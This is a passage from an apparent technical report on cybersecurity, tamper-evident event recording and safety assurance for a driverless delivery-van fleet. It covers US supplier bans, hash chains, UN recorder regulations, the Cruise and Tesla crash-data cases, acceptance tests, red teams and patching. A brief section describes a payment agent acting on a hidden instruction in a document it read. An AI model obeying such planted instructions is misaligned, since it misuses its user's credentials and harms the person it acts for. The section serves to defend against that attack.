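All these measures assume the operator can trust the companies that supply its software and radio equipment. The US Commerce Department doubts that suppliers under Chinese or Russian control can be trusted. Its rule, published in January 2025 and in effect since that March, bans the import and sale of connected cars and light vans that use these suppliers' software for automated driving or external communication. The ban also covers their communication hardware, but not cameras or lidars as such. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about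 4.5 tonnes) are exempt.

The rule's software ban starts with model year 2027, which went on sale during 2026, and its hardware ban starts with model year 2030. Companies can apply for authorisation to make otherwise prohibited sales.

The department argues that a foreign government could compel a supplier to hand over data about people and infrastructure, or to interfere with vehicles remotely. Inspecting a vehicle once would not rule out these risks, because a later update can change what it sends. The Unitree dispute supports this point, since outsiders still cannot establish what one robot transmits.

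China's government calls the rule discriminatory and says it stretches the idea of national security too far. Carmakers have warned that replacing suppliers takes years because new components must be designed and tested. Another objection is that the rule judges technology by who controls its supplier, not by how much data it collects. Volkswagen, a German company, stored its customers' locations with an American cloud provider, so a ban on Chinese and Russian components would not have prevented the exposure of that data.

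The rule reduces one risk that technical checks handle poorly, that of a supplier acting under orders from its government. It does not replace data minimisation, which limits the damage no matter who obtains the data. An operator of light delivery vehicles in the United States needs both, as well as written evidence from each supplier showing who develops and maintains its software.

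## Keeping records that show what caused an action

An operator that stores as little data as possible must still keep enough to explain an accident. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard for on-board recorders, points out that without a human driver, the driving system could be the only source of evidence about a collision.

### Four questions after a collision

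Suppose a staff member approves a left turn for a vehicle in the example fleet at a junction with a blocked view, and the vehicle makes the turn and hits a cyclist. Investigators have four questions.

| Question | What answers it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Which component acted? | Authenticated commands | The planner ordered the turn, and the steering controller carried it out |
| On which inputs and software version? | The inputs, and hashes of the software and models | An object list without the cyclist, from perception model 8.2 |
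| Under whose authority? | The login used and the approval's limits | Staff account 3 approved this turn after viewing image 902 |
| Who must answer for it? | Laws, contracts and professional duties | Still open |

Investigators can use a good record to answer the questions about component, inputs and authority, because those questions concern what happened. Responsibility for the collision depends on what each party owed the others. The manufacturer may have known that the model misses cyclists in low sun. The operator may have pressed its staff to answer within 30 seconds, or the cyclist may have ridden through a red light. Ali and colleagues list unclear responsibility among the risks of letting a remote service affect a physical system, and a more detailed log would not remove that risk.

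Even the question of authority needs care. The record identifies an account, and it identifies a person only if staff do not share logins.

The order of entries also does not prove that one event caused another. To test this, engineers can rerun the same planner version on the recorded object list with the cyclist added. If the planner now waits, the missed detection caused the turn. If it still turns, they have to look for a fault in the planner. This test works only if the record contains everything the planner used, including its settings and any random numbers.

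### A formal definition of accountability

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, define the property for cryptographic protocols. Their definition relies on a judge, which is a procedure that examines the evidence and names parties that broke the rules. A system is accountable for a particular goal if the judge meets two conditions, apart from a negligible probability of error:

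- The judge never blames a party that followed the rules.
- Whenever the goal fails, the judge blames a party that broke them, or at least narrows the blame to a specified group.

The type of cryptography determines how precisely the judge can assign blame. If a steering command carries a message authentication code, the judge can only narrow the blame to the planner and the steering controller, whereas a digital signature lets the judge identify the planner, unless somebody stole the private key.

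Under this definition, no record can make a fleet accountable for the goal "no collisions", because a collision can happen even when every party follows its rules. The judge would then have to blame somebody to meet one condition and nobody to meet the other. An operator therefore needs narrower goals, such as "every turn at a blocked junction has a valid approval based on an image less than a second old".

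### Choosing events and setting the clocks

The example vehicle stores the 1 kB summary of each perception cycle as one entry, which contains the object list, the planned path, the command and the versions in use. It adds separate entries when it starts up, excludes a sensor, misses a deadline, receives an approval or lets a technician log in. It also records actions it evaluated and rejected, because investigators often need to know why a vehicle did not brake. The fleet's entries total 180 GB a day, or about 66 TB a year.

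Investigators need accurate times to put the log entries in order. Suppose the brake controller logs a braking command at 0.100 seconds past noon and the perception computer logs a cyclist at 0.150. The vehicle seems to have braked before it detected the cyclist. But if the perception computer's clock is 80 milliseconds fast, the detection happened at 0.070, before the braking. The vehicle therefore synchronises its clocks and records the last measured difference between them so investigators can correct the times.

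### The rolling buffer and the trigger

The vehicle holds raw data in a rolling buffer, where new data overwrite the oldest, and saves the data from around a collision or an alarm. Holding 30 seconds of data takes 30 GB. The buffer should be in working memory, because a solid-state drive rated for 2,400 TB of writes would wear out in 67 days at 36 TB a day.

After a trigger, the recorder takes 20 seconds to write the full 40 GB recording at 2 GB a second. It needs a backup battery that lasts at least that long, because working memory loses its contents when the power fails. If the vehicle moves again after a collision, the movement counts as a new trigger because it may cause further injury.

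A 4 TB drive holds 100 such recordings. Someone trying to erase evidence could set off alarms until the drive was full, so the vehicle reserves space for collisions and does not overwrite those recordings until the operator has copied them. Uploading one recording at 8 megabits a second would take 11 hours, so the vehicle immediately sends the summaries from the minutes before the event, and staff collect the raw data by cable.

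### Hash chains, signatures and an outside copy

Somebody could still edit the entries later. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, H(eₖ))

Here eₖ is the entry for cycle k and H is the hash function. Changing entry 1,000 changes h₁₀₀₀ and every later hash.

The chain alone does not stop an administrator from rewriting the log, because an ordinary computer can recalculate a day's 360,000 hashes in about a second. A signature on the latest hash helps, but the operator may be able to make the vehicle sign a rewritten log. The latest hash therefore has to go to somebody the operator doesn't control.

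In the example fleet, each vehicle's security chip signs the latest hash once a minute, and the vehicle sends it to an independent testing organisation. Each 32-byte hash has a 64-byte signature, so sending 600 a day takes about 58 kB per vehicle. Once a hash is sent, the operator cannot change or remove an entry it covers without creating a mismatch. The operator could still rewrite entries made since the last hash, so the vehicle also sends one as soon as a trigger occurs. If the radio link fails, the vehicle sends the missing hashes when it returns, and investigators treat entries made during the outage with more caution.

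Until an event occurs, the testing organisation receives only hashes, so it learns nothing about customers or routes. If the operator deletes entries, the organisation can show that they are missing but cannot restore them.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

An insurer may need to check a single approval without seeing the vehicle's other records from that day. With the hash chain, checking an entry from the middle of the day requires about 180,000 later hashes, or 5.8 MB. A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes.

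To build the tree, the vehicle hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the root is

R = H(H(A, B), H(C, D))

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the operator gives the insurer that entry and the hashes D and H(A, B). The insurer hashes the entry to get C, combines it with D, combines the result with H(A, B), and compares the final value with R. A log of four entries requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the number of entries adds one more.

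A day's 360,000 entries fall between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so a proof needs 19 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes in total. The vehicle sends the signed root to the testing organisation every evening, and the insurer gets it from them rather than from the operator.

The proof shows that the entry was in the log when the vehicle made the root, but not that the entry is true. It also cannot show that an entry is absent from the log. The vehicle therefore numbers its entries, so an operator who claims that no approval arrived between two cycles can produce the two neighbouring entries and their consecutive numbers.

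### A recorder compromised before it writes

All these measures protect entries only after the recorder has written them. If an attacker takes over the logging program, the hashes already sent still protect earlier entries. But the attacker can invent new entries from then on, and the chain and signatures will preserve them along with the true ones.

Attestation may miss such an attack on a running program, so the best protection is a second record from a component the attacker does not control. The example vehicle's braking computer, which also runs the backup detector, keeps its own log with its own key. If the main log shows an empty road while the backup detector marked an occupied cell, investigators know that at least one is wrong. The control centre also records every approval it sends, and roadside cameras or another driver's recordings may provide evidence from outside the company.

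Separate logs require more keys, more storage and another clock to synchronise. They also help little if both computers receive the same false sensor data, because both records will then contain the same error.

### Where shared ledgers help

A shared ledger, often a blockchain, is a log that several organisations copy and extend by agreement. It can replace the testing organisation when there is no outsider that everyone trusts. A manufacturer, an operator, an insurer and a city could each hold a copy, and none of them could rewrite it without the others noticing.

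The members of a shared ledger need time to agree on new entries. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and handles around seven transactions a second, while the example fleet produces 5,000 entries a second. Ledgers with a small, fixed membership are much faster, but no vehicle should wait for several companies to agree on an entry before it brakes.

The ledger is therefore suitable for storing the fleet's 500 daily roots. It should not hold recordings, because personal data is hard to delete from a log designed to be permanent. It is also no better than an ordinary log at detecting a false entry. For one operator with a trusted testing organisation, the extra organisations add cost but little security. The case for a ledger is stronger in a port or city where competing fleets share roads and may later blame one another.

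### The recorder in the 2026 UN rules

Legislators have begun to require some of these records. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving, which countries can write into their own law. A parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Both provide for a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

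Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast that the rules would take effect in about a month.

Under GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must log time-stamped events, such as switching the driving system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and starting a fallback. It must also store a continuous series of data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. The drafting group has since moved this guidance into an annex of the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

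Images became mandatory late in the drafting of Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction to the draft that requires images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. A May amendment to the Global Technical Regulation contained the same interval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* mentions further changes to data recording in the final version of Regulation 185 but gives no figures, so the evidence that the final version kept the interval is good but indirect.

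How useful the images are depends on their resolution. *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation*, a talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo (2026), described that resolution as still under debate. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second is 105 metres from the point of impact 7 seconds before a collision. With a 60-degree lens, a pedestrian half a metre wide at that distance takes up 8 pixels of an image 1,920 pixels wide, and fewer than 3 if the recorder stores images only 640 pixels wide.

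According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere but must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. If a vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show when somebody switched the system on or off, but access to the exact times must be limited to protect personal data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft Global Technical Regulation, reports that the data must also be protected from manipulation and that manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret it. Without that information, fault codes don't show what caused an action.

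### The suppliers' objection and the case for the data

Car-parts makers welcomed the rules but objected to the amount of data to be stored. *Shaping the standard*, by their European association, CLEPA, warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs, complicate vehicle designs and make compliance slower to prove. It gives no figures, but the example fleet can be used for a rough estimate of storage costs. The estimate assumes that each vehicle has one trigger a week, or 26,000 a year across the fleet, and that the operator keeps each 14-second recording for a year at a storage price of 20 euros per terabyte a month.

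| What the operator keeps | Per trigger | Stored after a year | Monthly cost for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raw sensor data | 14 GB | 364 TB | 7,280 euros |
| Raw images from one camera | 700 MB | 18 TB | 364 euros |
| Compressed video, 4 megabits a second | 7 MB | 0.18 TB | 4 euros |

The need for storage is therefore a weak argument against keeping compressed images. The costs of crash-resistant memory, backup power and testing are harder to estimate, and CLEPA's point about complexity may be stronger for these requirements.

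Storage needs also depend on how often recording is triggered. The European Commission's proposal for a November 2025 drafting meeting included a trigger based on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, so a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead of a vehicle at its full speed of 15 metres per second is one second away. Such a trigger would capture near misses, which are useful to record because they are much more common than collisions. If the threshold were too high, harmless braking would also trigger recording. An increase from one trigger a week to one a day would require seven times the storage.

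US carmakers worry more about who will read the data. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supports the Global Technical Regulation but told the US road safety regulator that recorder data and safety documents together create a large body of evidence. US courts let opponents demand many documents before a trial, so the association fears "an unprecedented legal burden" and wants protection for internal safety analyses. Protecting engineers' candid assessments is reasonable, but the legal burden is a poor reason to withhold measurements of what a vehicle did, since the injured person usually has no other way to get them.

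*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a report for the British government, makes the best case for the recorder. Ordinary crash recorders typically save data only when a collision is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. European rules for these recorders (EUR-Lex) also exclude the location, date and time. Without those, an investigator cannot match a crash file to a remote approval or a software update.

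To keep the requirements proportionate, Chen and Hynd also asked collision investigators to separate essential data from useful extras, and drafted specifications only for the essential data. Regulators can then compare what the system did with what the manufacturer claimed it would do.

They note that if the record shows the automated system was driving, the law in Great Britain would hold the company responsible for the system liable, not the person in the car. The UN working party similarly agreed in 2022 that the data could be used in liability claims, but that this was not its main purpose (GlobalAutoRegs' *Inventory of best ADS storage practices* (2022)).

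### Cruise, October 2023

A complete recording is of little use if the company holding it does not explain its contents. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the taxi was supposed to clear the lane.

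The taxi had recorded all this, and Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They tried to show regulators the video that day but had connection problems, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Staff did not mention the dragging, intending the video to show it. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

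Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written reports to the federal road safety regulator, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Regulators had no copy of the recording that they could open themselves. Hash chains would not have helped, because nobody had altered the recording. To give regulators access, the example operator sends the testing organisation the summaries and video of every collision, and allows it to pass them to the authorities without asking the operator.

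### Tesla and the Benavides trial

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system he was supposed to supervise, and was reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent collision data to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find the data. According to an August 2025 report in The Washington Post, the lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered the copy from the car's computer. Tesla later found the data on its servers. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that anyone had deliberately hidden evidence.

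The victims' lawyers used the data at the 2025 trial to show what the car had detected before the crash. In August the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but Tesla could still appeal.

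The records showed that Autopilot was on and that the driver was pressing the accelerator. Both sides could use those facts, but the jury still had to decide how much each party was to blame. The case also shows why an outside copy is useful in practice. If an independent organisation had received even the hash and the file name within a minute of the crash, nobody could have disputed for years whether the data existed.

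### Software agents with borrowed credentials

A software agent often works through its user's account. If the example operator's invoice agent logged in as an accountant, the bank's log would list the accountant for every payment, whether she made it herself or the agent made it after reading a hidden instruction. In the second case, the entry would be authentic but would wrongly attribute the agent's action to her.

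The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and to record separately whom it acts for. The internet standard RFC 8693 provides a format for naming both the person who delegated a task and the program carrying it out in an access token, the digital pass that a program presents to a service. A log entry could then read "invoice agent 7, for accountant 12, invoice 311, up to 500 euros, valid for 10 minutes".

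The log should also record the version of the agent's model, its standing instructions and a hash of every document it read. The agent's explanation of a payment is model output like any other and may be wrong, so investigators should test it by running the task again without the suspicious document. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so they may have to repeat the test many times.

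If the agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second needs its own identity, with permissions no wider than those of the first. Without separate identities, the operator can trace the authority for an action only as far as a shared account. Separate identities also let the operator block one agent without locking out the accountant.

Records of what caused an action do not settle every dispute about authority. For example, an accountant might allow an agent to pay invoices, and it might then pay a forged one that she did not choose to pay. Whether she, her employer or the agent's supplier bears the loss depends on their contracts and on the checks each had agreed to make.

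## Judging whether a system is ready for service

Before a vehicle makes its first delivery, the operator has to check that vehicle as well as the design, because a technician can leave a debug port open even when the design requires every port to be locked. Somebody must also decide whether the evidence for the whole fleet is good enough, and in many countries a public authority has to agree.

### Seven acceptance checks

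The example operator defines failure before it starts testing, because people under pressure to launch can easily explain a bad result away afterwards.

| Check | What the operator does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Compares the software hashes and settings of all 20 computers with the approved list | An unknown hash, an open debug port or an unregistered part |
| Keys | Has each vehicle create its own keys | Two vehicles share a key, or a copy of a private key exists elsewhere |
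| Test accounts | Tries every login and certificate that the developers used | Any of them still works |
| Software components | Obtains a list of all components and scans the installed programs | The scan finds an unlisted component, or a known flaw that an attacker can reach |
| Threats | Tests the protection against every threat with a risk of 3 or more | An attack succeeds, or a threat has no test |
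| Fallback and incident response | Disconnects 50 vehicles without warning the staff | A vehicle stops in a traffic lane with a free bay in reach, or staff take over 15 minutes to clear it |
| Remaining risk | Has a named manager sign for each risk that remains | Nobody signs, or the signer has no power to postpone the launch |

All 500 vehicles go through the configuration, key and test account checks, and any vehicle that fails stays at the depot. A failure in any other check holds back the whole fleet.

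The first key is the hardest to issue because a new vehicle cannot yet prove its identity to the operator. The chip maker therefore installs an identity key and a certificate in each security chip at the factory. At the depot, the chip generates a new key pair and uses the factory key to sign its request for an operator certificate. The operator's server checks the signature and compares the chip's serial number with the one the technician scanned. It also compares the new public key with those of the other vehicles, since a match would suggest a copied chip or a faulty random number generator. Finally, the technician sends the vehicle a command authenticated with another vehicle's key, and the vehicle must reject it.

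The component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every program and library with its version and supplier. When somebody publishes a flaw in a library, the operator can find out within minutes which vehicles use that library. For a learned model, the list should also include the base model and the sources of the training data.

The operator uses risk ratings to decide which threats to test, so a rating that is too low can leave a threat untested. The network intrusion had a risk rating of 2 before AI models made such attacks faster, and under that rating the operator would have skipped the test. The rehearsal also includes a simulated theft of the update signing key, and it fails if nobody on duty has the authority to pause the fleet.

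### An assurance case for the example fleet

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated claims in a stated environment. Its purpose is to explain why the fleet is safe enough, which passing seven checks does not do. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, say an assurance case should address at least four questions: what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it is trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether it will stay trustworthy as threats and surroundings change and parts fail.

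A small case for the example fleet has one claim for each property.

| Property | Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | No single outside failure leaves more than ten vehicles standing in traffic | Drills with 50 vehicles, simulation of all 500 | Enough parking places are free |
| Integrity | False data from one sensor cannot make a vehicle drive into an occupied space | Proof of the rule that checks driving commands, spoofing tests on a track | An attacker cannot deceive several sensors consistently |
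| Confidentiality | A thief with one vehicle cannot read its stored video or obtain another vehicle's keys | An outside laboratory's attack on a parked vehicle | Nobody finds a cheap way into the security chip within 15 years |
| Accountability | Outsiders can establish which inputs, software and approval led to any movement | The testing organisation reconstructs 20 staged incidents | The attacker did not control the recorder before the incident |

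Evidence supports a claim only through an argument that connects the two. For availability, the argument is that a vehicle that loses its connection will not be stranded in traffic, because it always has a parking bay within reach and can get there without a connection. Writing this down exposes a flaw, since the same bay may be the fallback for 30 vehicles. A drill with 50 vehicles might not reveal the problem if they are spread across the city. The operator can prevent it by assigning vehicles different bays while they are still connected.

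A claim that depends on several plausible assumptions can still be doubtful. If a claim needs four independent assumptions and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 percent. The operator should therefore test the weakest assumption next instead of adding evidence for one that is already well supported.

### Grading the evidence

The kinds of evidence below run from the most abstract to the closest to real service.

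| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A property holds for every input in a model | Whether the model matches the vehicle |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in many rare or dangerous scenes | Real sensors, timing and people |
| Hardware test | Real timing and electronics under attack | Scenes that the testers did not choose |
| Field test | How the whole system works on real streets | Rare events and most attacks |
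| Audited operation | Failure rates in service, from records that outsiders have checked | Attacks that nobody has yet tried |

Evidence lower in the table is more realistic but not always stronger. A year of audited operation without an attack is little evidence of how the system would respond to one, while a proof can cover every case within its model.

Moving down the table often reveals mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to catch space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as collision avoidance and grip force, and checked them with proofs and monitoring programs. The monitors detected deliberately introduced faults, but some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want engineers to justify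 their confidence in both the simulated behaviour and the simulator's software.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the operator tries an attack 300 times and the vehicle resists every time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

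The failure rate is thus probably below about 1 percent. A quick approximation for any number of clean trials n is 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% is weak assurance for a fleet. If each of the 500 vehicles met this attack once a month, the fleet could still have five failures a month. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A software agent may complete these overnight, but a vehicle would need 5,000 hours at ten minutes a trial. Rarer harm takes even more testing. To show fewer than one fatal collision per 100 million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one. That would take all 500 vehicles about three years at 10 hours a day, even if they always drove at full speed.

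The calculation also requires independent trials. If the operator runs 30 trials at each of ten junctions, and the outcome depends entirely on the junction, the operator effectively has ten trials and the upper bound is 26 percent.

An attacker who adapts violates the remaining condition, that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Suppose one in 1,000 variants of a printed sign deceives the vehicle. A test with 300 random variants has a 74 percent chance of finding none that work. An attacker with a second-hand perception computer can try one variant a minute, find a successful one after about 17 hours on average, and then use it every time. The failure rate in the attack is then close to 100 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random variants. One of the consistency checks in the drone study failed in the same way when researchers designed their pattern to evade it.

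### Red teams, proofs and monitoring

An operator pays a red team to attack its system and to change methods when one fails. To match a determined attacker, the example operator gives its team a spare vehicle computer and a copy of the perception model. The team also uses an AI model to attack the offices and update servers, as a real attacker might. If the team finds nothing in 20 working days, the assurance case should record that one team with known skills and access needed more than 20 days, rather than treat the result as a failure rate.

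Formal verification, which proves a property mathematically, removes the need to guess which inputs an attacker will choose. It works best on small parts, such as the rule that rejects "continue" when the backup detector marks an occupied cell within the braking distance. A grid of 400 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of free and occupied cells, far too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions. If it assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a wet road allows only half that, the vehicle needs 45 metres to stop instead of 22.5.

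Large perception networks are poorly suited to proof. Researchers often try to prove that small changes to a single image leave the network's output unchanged. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such proofs do not support a claim that the whole system is robust, and that it may be impossible to verify some vision networks against the properties that matter for safety. They see more scope for proofs about planning software.

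Monitoring after release can catch some of the problems that earlier testing missed. The operator compares the rates of alarms and failures in service with those in the assurance case, and reopens a claim when a new attack appears or an assumption proves wrong. But an attack may harm a vehicle or customer before monitoring reveals it, so monitoring does not justify skipping a test that the operator could have run before launch.

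### UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity

Public authorities also judge whether a vehicle type is ready before they let it onto the market. Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2025), an authority first certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding and handling risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority then approves each vehicle type.

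For type approval, the authority checks documents on the risk assessment, suppliers, protective measures and attack detection. The authority or its technical service must also test a sample of the measures on a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on high risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment is incomplete or the manufacturer did not test enough. In the European Union, all new vehicles have had to comply since July 2024. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, so a manufacturer can reuse the threat analysis it did for that standard.

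The manufacturer's duties last until no vehicle of the type remains in operation. The manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and deal with weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. The approval documents need to remain available for only ten years after production ends. A vehicle built on the last day of production and used for 15 years could therefore spend its last five years in use with no approval documents available.

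### The two UN instruments of June 2026

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation that governments adopted on 24 June 2026 cover how well a vehicle drives, which Regulation 155 does not. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists goods vehicles among the categories that the new UN Regulation covers, so it would apply to delivery vans.

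Both instruments have the same technical basis:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, with periodic internal and external audits.
- It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and shows that its simulation tools are credible.
- It submits a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and authorities may demand more tests.
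- It monitors vehicles in service and reports serious events.

The vehicles also need the recorder known as a DSSAD.

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance limits. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers can explain how they apply the comparison, and no single method is presumed to be better.

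The safety case might suggest a closer link to security than exists. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that driving systems must include cybersecurity and software update capabilities. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the rules as consistent with Regulation 155 and its counterpart on updates, Regulation 156. Where Regulation 155 applies, a driverless van also needs approval under it. With separate safety and security files, the safety team may assume that sensor data is genuine while the security team never considers how false data would affect the driving. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a joint hazard analysis, which engineers review whenever a safety component changes or new threats emerge.

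### Approval and self-certification

The two instruments differ mainly in legal force. The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. It can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and under the United Nations notice a country may accept it but postpone applying it. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement, which provides no mutual recognition. It has existed since the June vote but binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each signatory is expected to start that process and to give written reasons if it cannot finish. China is already drafting more detailed mandatory standards on this basis, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical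 regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority examines the evidence before a vehicle is sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. US safety standards must by law be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a flexible safety case. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the UN text. A manufacturer could still write a safety case voluntarily, but nobody outside the company would have to read it before launch.

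### Criticism of process audits

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warns that without independent assessment they could become "a documentation exercise". It also asks how anyone will measure whether a system is equivalent to a careful driver, and wants companies to report distance driven as well as crashes. Distance matters because three crashes in one million kilometres is a rate 100 times higher than three in 100 million.

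Sampling has a similar weakness under Regulation 155. If a vehicle type has 12 high risks and the authority tests the protections against four of them, chosen at random, it will miss a single faulty protection two times out of three. Outside researchers can find some of what authorities miss. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025), a study of Tesla vehicles, found them susceptible to basic attacks on the mobile connection and matched each weakness to a UN requirement. But researchers usually cannot control a car's mobile subscription, so they see little of what happens after the car logs in to the network.

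Critics could also object that the people who audit the company may not know the vehicle. A May 2026 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), would require the same authority to issue both the management certificate and the type approval. In September, the UN cybersecurity group was still reviewing proposals on authority arrangements.

The best argument for auditing a manufacturer's processes is that a fixed test covers one version on one day, and the manufacturer can tune its vehicle to pass. An audit can examine how quickly the company repairs weaknesses that nobody knew about at approval. Quick repair matters a great deal over 15 years, but it doesn't show that today's brakes reject a forged command. Authorities therefore need both audits and tests, and they should choose some tests without telling the manufacturer in advance. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving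 Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, similarly treats the new rules as a beginning and operational experience as the true test.

### Robots and industrial machines

Makers of warehouse robots face similar questions, although their robots don't need road approval. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and gives each a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels define the assumed attacker more explicitly than Regulation 155 does, though AI models blur them by giving unskilled attackers abilities they would otherwise lack.

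The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires safety-related control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must take part in the assessment if a safety function relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour.

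## Updating and repairing systems in service

A vehicle that passes every check at launch will still need security fixes, because researchers and attackers keep finding flaws during its 15 years on the road. An over-the-air update can fix a flaw in all 500 vehicles of the example fleet overnight, but a faulty or forged update can spread just as fast.

### One fix from report to fleet

Suppose an outside researcher tells the operator that a malformed traffic-signal message makes a vehicle's communication computer run code chosen by the sender.

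| Step | Day | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | 0 | Answers the researcher and agrees when to publish the flaw |
| Reproduce | 1 | Triggers the flaw on a spare computer and finds the affected vehicles in the component lists |
| Rank | 1 | Scores the attack at 5 points with a severe impact, which gives a risk of 5 |
| Restrict | 1 | Makes all vehicles discard traffic-signal messages before the flawed program reads them |
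| Repair | 2–4 | Corrects the program and looks for the same mistake in others |
| Test | 5–6 | Repeats the attack with variations, then reruns the driving, deadline and fallback tests |
| Sign | 7 | Has two people approve and sign the new version |
| Release | From 7 | Sends it to a few vehicles first, then to the rest |
| Confirm | After each stage | Checks the attestation reports and repeats the attack on updated vehicles |

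The restriction does little harm here, because the cameras can still see the signals, and it removes the pressure to skip tests. The last step needs both attestation, to show that a vehicle loaded the new program, and a repeat of the attack, to show that the program is no longer vulnerable. Vehicles in the workshop miss the release, so the server withholds their delivery orders until they have installed it.

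If the new version causes trouble, the vehicle rolls back to the old one, which it keeps in a second storage area. This can conflict with secure boot, which rejects software below a minimum version number. If the operator raises the minimum during installation, the vehicle cannot go back, but if the operator never raises it, an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable version. The example operator therefore raises the minimum only after confirming the release on the whole fleet. The restriction also stays in force until then, because a rollback would restore the vulnerability.

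### Operating limits while a fix is unfinished

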